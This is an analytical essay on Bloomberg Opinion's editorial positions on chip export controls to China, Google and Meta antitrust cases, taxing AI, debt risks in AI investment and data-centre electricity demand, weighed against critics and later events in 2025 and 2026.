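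On balance, the controls seem to have delayed China. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concluded that they can do this but can't secure a lasting American lead, and recommended combining narrower restrictions with sustained investment at home. The value of a delay depends on how the leading country uses it. The Times gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find ways into banks, hospitals and energy grids. Anthropic first gave it to some government agencies and a small number of companies so they could repair their own systems. Developers of the Firefox browser said it helped them fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, attackers might have had that head start.

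Chinese-linked hackers have already broken into US government systems, and a more capable model would make such attacks easier. This answers Wilkins (2026), who asked in *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?* what competition in a global market has to do with national security, and suspected that Washington's real aim was to protect its economic dominance. That may well be one of Washington's motives, but the security risk would exist regardless.

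By November 2026, when Wilkins wrote, nearly every American lawmaker opposed the sales. A scandal over Huang's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy had hardened opinion. Huang was no longer running Nvidia, although AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) raised the possibility of his return. Emily Harding of CSIS said some policymakers felt misled by the claim that selling chips would hold back China's own industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

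The government proposed to make it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips remotely or to obtain smuggled ones. In *Nvidia*, a National Review post, Stuttaford (2026) called this good and overdue. Brookings had identified both loopholes after DeepSeek's success: a black market in chips, and computing power that Chinese companies could use in other countries without owning the hardware. The Washington Examiner's editorial board doubted that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would enforce controls he had resisted. Its editorial, linked from RealClearPolitics' *Congress Must Hold Lutnick To the New China Chip Rule* (2026), asked Congress to make sure that he did.

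### The board's test for antitrust

Export controls restrict sales that both buyer and seller want, because those sales endanger other people. In antitrust cases, the board has mainly asked whether government intervention would make the customers themselves better off.

The board applied this test to Google in the editorial *Why Is Barr Going After Google?* (7 July 2020). The Justice Department was preparing a case against the company, and the board suspected a political motive. A whistleblower had testified that the attorney general, William Barr, pressed antitrust prosecutors to harass carmakers, and Barr had hinted on Fox News that he might use antitrust law against technology companies for allegedly censoring conservatives. The board replied that the accusation was false and that companies had the right to favour some views anyway. It added that intervening where consumers had suffered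 no obvious harm was "a recipe for disaster", even if the department's motives were pure.

A July 2024 editorial on Europe's Digital Markets Act has the fullest statement of the test. The Taipei Times (2024) printed it with the same closing line about "the views of the editors" that ends Bloomberg's own editorials, so it is almost certainly the board's. The Act sets rules in advance for the largest technology companies, or "gatekeepers", and allows fines of up to a fifth of their worldwide revenue. The board thought that Amazon, Apple and Google "deservedly dominate" their markets, and cited an estimate that digital products are worth more than $2.5 trillion a year to consumers. But it accepted that Amazon might mistreat the small retailers that depend on it, that Apple and Google can bury competitors in their app stores or search results, and that all three can afford to co-opt promising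 challengers. The resulting harm could be less choice, worse products or higher prices, and a more stagnant economy.

The test therefore covers more than consumer prices, but a company doesn't meet it just by being large. The board also had some sympathy for the European approach, because it considered ordinary antitrust enforcement a "slow-motion bludgeon" that reaches a market too late. But it doubted the results. The Act had made some apps and browsers easier to get, though perhaps few people wanted them. Meanwhile, Apple and Meta had delayed new AI features in Europe and blamed uncertainty about the rules, though they had an obvious interest in that explanation. The board ended by advising regulators, "If it would not make people better off, do not do it."

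By May 2025 Google had lost the search case, and the court was considering remedies. Advisor Perspectives' *Note to Feds* (2025) has no byline, but it is probably also the board's because it reasons much like the other two articles. It called the ruling "rather puzzling". Google had paid Apple, Mozilla and others to make its search engine the default in their browsers and devices, but users could switch with "trivial ease". The article argued that the least harmful remedy would be to ban only these contracts, though even this might bankrupt Mozilla, which got 85% of its revenue from them. It opposed the Justice Department's proposals to make Google sell its Chrome browser and license its search data to competitors. A new owner of Chrome would probably keep Google as the default, and Europeans who have to choose a search engine still overwhelmingly choose Google.

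No board editorials have been found on the Meta case, Lina Khan's time as head of the Federal Trade Commission, or Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

### The case against the board

Khan made the best-known objection to the board's kind of test in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, before she joined the government. She argued that judging companies by the immediate effect on consumers misses much of the market power of modern platforms. A company can keep prices low for years while it drives out rivals and makes other businesses depend on it. By the time customers notice any harm, they may have nobody left to switch to. The Washington Examiner's *Lina Khan’s career rehab*, which is hostile to her, quotes her main claim that the traditional standard is "unequipped" for the task.

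The board's list of harms partly answers this objection, since it includes less choice and a stagnant economy. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much the government must prove before it acts. According to *Antitrust Undone* (Barnett, 2026), American law requires proof of harm to competition and is neutral about size, whereas the European approach puts more weight on fairness and on spreading economic power. Barnett prefers the American model. Its weakness is that lost competition is hard to prove, because nobody can observe the search engines that entrepreneurs would have built if Google had been less dominant.

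The judge in the search case, Amit Mehta, thought he had enough evidence of that loss. Tech Policy Press' *Google is a Monopolist* emphasises his finding that the default agreements had removed other companies' incentive to invest in a search engine and had kept Apple from becoming a competitor. The May 2025 article said the contracts were not exclusive. But if almost everyone would choose Google anyway, it is hard to see why Google paid Mozilla so much that the payments made up most of Mozilla's income. Europeans may choose Google because it is better, but it is better partly because years as the default gave it more searches to learn from.

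Supporters of a break-up wanted the court to go much further. The Sling's *Antitrust Liability Obligates Structural Change* cited the cases of Standard Oil in the 1910s and AT&T in the 1980s, in which courts reorganised dominant companies instead of policing their behaviour. Montoya, in *It's Time To Imagine Chrome Without Google*, argued that separating the browser would benefit security, innovation and users. The prediction that Chrome's new owner would keep Google as its default is a good argument against a sale without other remedies. It is weaker if the court also bans payments for default placement, because the new owner would then have less reason to prefer Google.

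### How the cases ended

In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He barred exclusive distribution deals but let Google keep paying for default placement. *Competition law won't break up Big Tech*, an article listed by Stanford Law School, criticised this for leaving some of Google's anticompetitive behaviour untouched. Mehta was more lenient on payments than the May article, which had been willing to accept a ban on the contracts. But he ordered Google to license some of its search data and results to rivals, which the May article had opposed.

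Mehta's order also bars Google from using its app store or Maps to force phone makers to install its Gemini AI app, The Sling reported. The Justice Department had argued that generative AI might be the best hope for real competition in search. If so, the data could be more valuable to AI companies than to conventional search engines.

Google lost a second federal antitrust case in April 2025, over the technology that matches buyers and sellers of online advertising. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Twice a Monopolist. Fixing It Will Be the Hard Part* (2025), the government would probably seek the sale of Google's ad exchange. A trial on remedies was due that September, and MLex (2025) reported that Google would probably appeal in both cases. The EU's competition chief had also raised the possibility of breaking up the advertising business.

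Meta won its antitrust case in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's claim that it had monopolised social networking. The FTC had left TikTok out of its market definition, which Techdirt's *If Your Antitrust Case Depends On Pretending TikTok Doesn’t Exist* described as the fatal mistake. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Meta Loss Shows Enforcers in a Bind Against Tech* (2025) made the more general point that antitrust cases take so long that, by the time a court orders a remedy, the market may have had a decade to change since investigators first studied it.

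These results support the board's complaint about slow enforcement more than they support its 2020 editorial on Google. Techdirt agreed that the Google case had begun as a campaign stunt by Barr. But the Biden administration continued the case, and the judge found that Google had broken the law. The board may have been right about Barr's motives but underestimated the case.

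## Taxing AI and guarding against a financial bust

In 2026 the board published two long arguments about the economics of AI. In April it said the government should not use taxes to slow the technology. In February it warned that the companies funding AI could lose a great deal of money, and that regulators were doing too little to stop those losses from spreading.

### The case against taxing AI

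In its editorial of 29 April 2026, Bloomberg Opinion's board responded to proposals to tax AI services and investment so that companies would replace workers more slowly. The board accepted that AI could radically change most jobs and eliminate many. But it argued that living standards rise only when productivity does, and that AI could raise productivity so much because it is so disruptive. The board thought slowing AI down made no more sense than delaying electrification in the 1880s. It added that the United States would lose ground to its main competitors if other countries pressed ahead.

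The comparison with electricity is weakest on speed. American factories took decades to electrify, but the board itself expects "extraordinarily fast adoption" of AI and abrupt shifts in the demand for labour. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made speed central to his case for an AI tax in The American Prospect, calling slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug" because it delays layoffs and gives workers time to adapt. He would spend the revenue on creating jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, and adjust the tax rate as needed.

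The board's point about productivity doesn't fully address Casar's argument, since a worker who loses a job sooner isn't automatically entitled to a share of the gains. But his tax would be hard to set, because unemployment also rises in recessions and officials would have to work out how much of any increase was due to AI.

### Whether a tax can separate automation from augmentation

More moderate advocates want a tax to steer AI instead of slowing it. The tax would discourage automation, where AI does a task in the worker's place, and spare augmentation, where AI makes the worker more productive. The board thought the distinction valid in theory but "all but impossible" to act on wisely. Most jobs are bundles of tasks, so software that automates one task frees the worker to do more of the others. The board added that nobody can yet predict which skills employers will want.

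Customer service is a good test of this. FA Magazine (2025) describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who found that AI assistance raised call-centre workers' productivity by 15%, and by more than 30% for the less experienced. That looks like augmentation, because a person still handles the customer. But if each worker handles 15% more calls and the number of calls stays the same, the centre needs about 13% fewer workers. The board is right about this job, because whether anyone loses work depends on how many people call, and a tax official can't learn that by inspecting the software.

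The argument is weaker when AI takes over the whole bundle of tasks. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) gives telephone switchboard operators as an example of workers whom technology replaced outright. A chatbot that handles every call would be closer to that case, and officials could identify it more easily. The same post quotes the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, who define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Even the call-centre assistant may not meet that definition, because it helps beginners most, which could make a veteran's experience worth less to the employer.

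The best economic case for intervening starts from the fact that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, and it doesn't require officials to distinguish between kinds of software. In a 2020 paper, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo put the tax on labour at more than 25% and the tax on equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 and a machine can do it for $105. Without taxes, the company would keep the worker. If the rates work roughly like surcharges, the worker costs $125 and the machine about $110, so the company automates even though the machine is the less efficient choice.

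Automation of this kind adds nothing to productivity, so the board's main argument is no reason to protect it. The three economists would first narrow the gap between the two tax rates, and they considered a special tax on automation second-best. The editorial did not discuss this version of the case. Brookings's survey of ideas for helping workers includes proposals to stop the tax code from accelerating automation.

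### What the board would do instead

The board wanted governments to help workers adjust. It asked state and federal policymakers to roll back occupational licensing, the rules on who may practise a trade or profession, because AI will let people take on more demanding work. Its example was nurse practitioners doing what only doctors used to do. It wanted a better safety net for displaced workers, larger tax incentives for retraining, and a bigger earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners. It also favoured moving some taxation from wages to consumption.

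The board also proposed reforming unemployment insurance so that it no longer deters employers from hiring people they may not keep. The deterrent dates from 1935, when the government sought to discourage layoffs by making employers who let more workers go pay a higher payroll tax on those who remained (The Japan Times, 2023). This is already a tax on displacement, whether the employer automated the job or lost customers. If Congress removed it, hiring would become less risky, but replacing workers with AI would also become a little cheaper, an effect the board did not consider.

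The two tax proposals would probably do less for workers than the board expected when it said that both would raise the demand for labour. The tax credit mainly makes people more willing to work, and employers hire more only if this lets them pay lower wages. A shift towards taxing consumption would cut the tax on wages but take much of the money back when workers spend their pay. Most of the board's programme would also need new money, but the board did not say how much or, unlike Casar, where it would come from.

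Clive Crook had discussed many of the same issues in his signed column a few weeks earlier. He also thought that taxing automation "could easily backfire", and he blamed licensing more forcefully, saying that in some cases it might have squeezed low and middle incomes as much as automation had. But he took the worry behind the taxes more seriously than the board did. He acknowledged that the tax code favours automation, and said that leading AI companies seem to want people out of production "almost as an end in itself". He also called for more public spending on basic research, which is not on the editorial's list.

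Crook put his hopes in new kinds of work, but the research he cited, by Autor and others, found that such work goes disproportionately to younger and relatively well-educated people. It may not help an older call-centre worker much. His optimism also depends on his view that artificial general intelligence is "still far off" and that skilled people using AI will outperform AI alone until it arrives. The editorial did not make those predictions, but its argument about bundles of tasks depends on a similar assumption, because workers can move on to the remaining tasks only if AI can't do those too.

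### Why debt decides how bad a bust would be

Bloomberg's subscription page dates Bloomberg Opinion's *AI can be transformational and still be a bubble* to 12 February 2026. It is easy to confuse with Dudley's *AI Can Transform the Economy and Still Be a Bubble*, a signed column from October 2025.

The board expected the hyperscalers, the companies that build and run most AI data centres, to invest more than $3 trillion through 2030. It judged from the history of cars and broadband that most of them would not earn the returns they hoped for. Six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) made up about $15 trillion of the S&P 500's total value of nearly $60 trillion, so a 10% fall in their shares would cost shareholders $1.5 trillion. The board estimated the same loss from Nvidia alone if investors came to value its earnings no more highly than those of the average company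 in the index.

A loss of that size need not cause a crisis. When the dot-com boom ended in the early 2000s, the losses were spread across many shareholders, who cut their spending, and the recession was fairly mild. The subprime mortgage bust caused a global disaster because financial institutions held investments that suffered catastrophic losses when defaults rose slightly. The board also cited the 2021 collapse of the investment firm Archegos, which cost a handful of lenders more than $10 billion, less than a hundredth of $1.5 trillion.

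The difference is leverage, or investing with borrowed money. An investor who buys $100 of shares outright loses $10 if they fall by 10%, and nobody else is affected. If the investor borrowed $95 of the price, the same fall wipes out their own $5 and leaves the lenders with a $5 loss. Lenders who expect such losses demand their money back, which forces the investor to sell and pushes prices down for everyone else.

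The board did not think all AI debt was dangerous. Meta had kept the $30 billion of borrowing for its Louisiana data centre off its balance sheet, but it effectively guaranteed the payments and could afford them. Most of the bondholders were mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. The board worried more about loans that are harder to trace:

- Insurance companies lend privately to hyperscalers, and some of these insurers increasingly rely on short-term funding that could dry up.
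- Private-credit firms, which lend outside the banking system, had lent an estimated $200 billion, some of it probably borrowed from banks.
- Financiers had packaged tens of billions of dollars more into securities with different levels of risk.

It also pointed to software companies, which owe hundreds of billions and whose business AI threatens. Small investors were soon pulling money out of private-credit funds because they feared defaults, including among software borrowers, according to Davies (2026) in *Private Credit Is Sickly. Banks Aren’t the Cure*, a signed column of 2 March.

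These sums are small beside $15 trillion of shares, so the board's case depended on debt growing quickly and nobody knowing who would bear the losses. The board wanted the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators, to collect the data and find where leverage was concentrated. It also wanted regulators to insist on ample equity capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its creditors lose anything. That capital would help even if the council misjudged where the leverage was.

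Others disagreed with the board from both sides. AEI's *Is AI a Circular Money Machine?* argued that AI companies' investments in one another were less worrying, and a sensible way to share risk while business models are unsettled. The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* warned that booms with little debt also end in painful busts. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by Sherer at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, urged policymakers to prepare now to refuse a rescue. Following the board's advice first would make that easier, because a government can hardly refuse to step in when losses threaten its banks.

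### What regulators and borrowers did next

Regulators moved the other way on 19 March 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed lower capital requirements for the largest banks. Kress's *Courting Crisis* described the proposal as part of a sustained campaign to undo the rules adopted after the financial crisis. The board objected in another editorial, *Wall Street Leverage Won't Help Main Street*, which appeared in Advisor Perspectives in May 2026. Three years earlier, regulators had wanted the biggest banks to hold about 19% more capital, and now they wanted a cut of about 6%, which made the new target about a fifth lower than the old one.

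The Financial Services Forum's *Large Bank Capital and Reality*, which argues the big banks' side, called the change modest. That is fair compared with existing requirements, because the 2023 increase never took effect. The board's more important objection was that banks were unlikely to lend much more to households and small businesses. It expected some to expand trading or lend to private-credit funds and other non-bank lenders, already banks' fastest-growing loan category. The editorial did not mention AI, but in February the board had feared that AI losses could reach the banks through such lending, among other routes. The editorial recommended higher capital requirements for some of these loans and a stronger leverage ratio, which compares a bank's equity with its total assets regardless of how risky each asset is.

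There is no sign that the oversight council has carried out the analysis the board asked for. The Federal Reserve set up a working group on AI in the summer, but its chairman, Kevin Warsh, did not mention financial stability when he announced it, according to a commentary by Berkeley researcher Brian Judge (2026) for the Chinese business site Yicai.

Meanwhile the spending grew. By August the hyperscalers were planning to invest $725 billion in 2026 and $900 billion in 2027, according to a newsletter from West Virginia University (2026). Those two years would account for more than half of the $3 trillion that the board had expected through 2030. More of the money was also borrowed, and Advisor Perspectives reported that debt secured on AI chips was on course to become a trillion-dollar market. The investor Ruchir Sharma estimated in Foreign Affairs that hidden obligations such as off-balance-sheet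 leases would add about $3 trillion over the next decade, according to a Chinese summary of his article in Huxiu's *Who Will Pierce the AI Bubble?* (2026).

Judge identified a weakness in this debt that the board had not mentioned. Chips make up about half the cost of an AI data centre and are nearly useless after three to five years, so the collateral, unlike a bankrupt railway's track, may lose its value before the borrower has repaid the loan.

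The S&P 500 fell 3.7% on 20 November 2026 and ended more than 10% below its recent high, as Rennison (2026) reported in *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify*. Investors had first worried whether profits would justify the AI industry's debt-fuelled spending, and then about a leadership crisis at Nvidia and new obstacles to building data centres. Nvidia's shares lost 14% that day, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

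At the index's February value, a 10% fall is about $6 trillion, four times the loss in the board's Nvidia example. But ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026) noted that falls of this size are not that unusual. The fall also mainly tested how shareholders cope with losses, while the board feared more that lenders could not cope with them.

### Data centres and electricity

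On 5 May 2026, in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Aren't the Enemy* (2026), the board called a moratorium on data centres "a historic mistake". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Centers Are Not the Villain* (2026) observed that opposition to data centres had united politicians as far apart as the socialist senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a national moratorium, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis.

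Bloomberg Opinion's board argued that data centres bring large benefits and that governments can manage the drawbacks. Data centres supply nearly half the revenue of Loudoun County, Virginia, and use few public services. The board also cited an estimate that xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, one of the world's largest data centres, has the same water footprint as about two and a half fast-food restaurants. The comparison may be less reassuring than it sounds, because a restaurant's footprint usually includes the water farmers used to produce the food.

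Electricity is the harder problem. Data centres' worldwide demand for power rose 17% in 2025 and could double by 2030, and in some areas a large new site may wait seven years for a grid connection. The board wanted governments to make companies pay for the grid upgrades they need, let them generate more of their own power, and speed up permits and the building of transmission lines. Seven large AI companies had already promised at the White House in March to cover such upgrades, but the board wanted governments to require it.

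Households had reason to want more than a promise. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) reports that American utilities asked regulators for a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025, and that about one household in six was behind on its bills. It names data centres as a particularly noticeable cause of rising prices. The board's rule would protect customers from the cost of new lines and substations, but it would do less about the price of the power itself, which can rise for everyone when demand grows faster than supply.

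The board also counted the investment that local opposition had impeded, at least $156 billion, as a cost. Three months earlier, it had predicted that most of the big companies would be disappointed by their returns. If so, some of the impeded projects might have lost money anyway. *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026) reported that AI shares fell just after the November midterm elections because investors feared that Democratic gains would slow construction. No later board editorial on AI and jobs, debt or electricity has been found.
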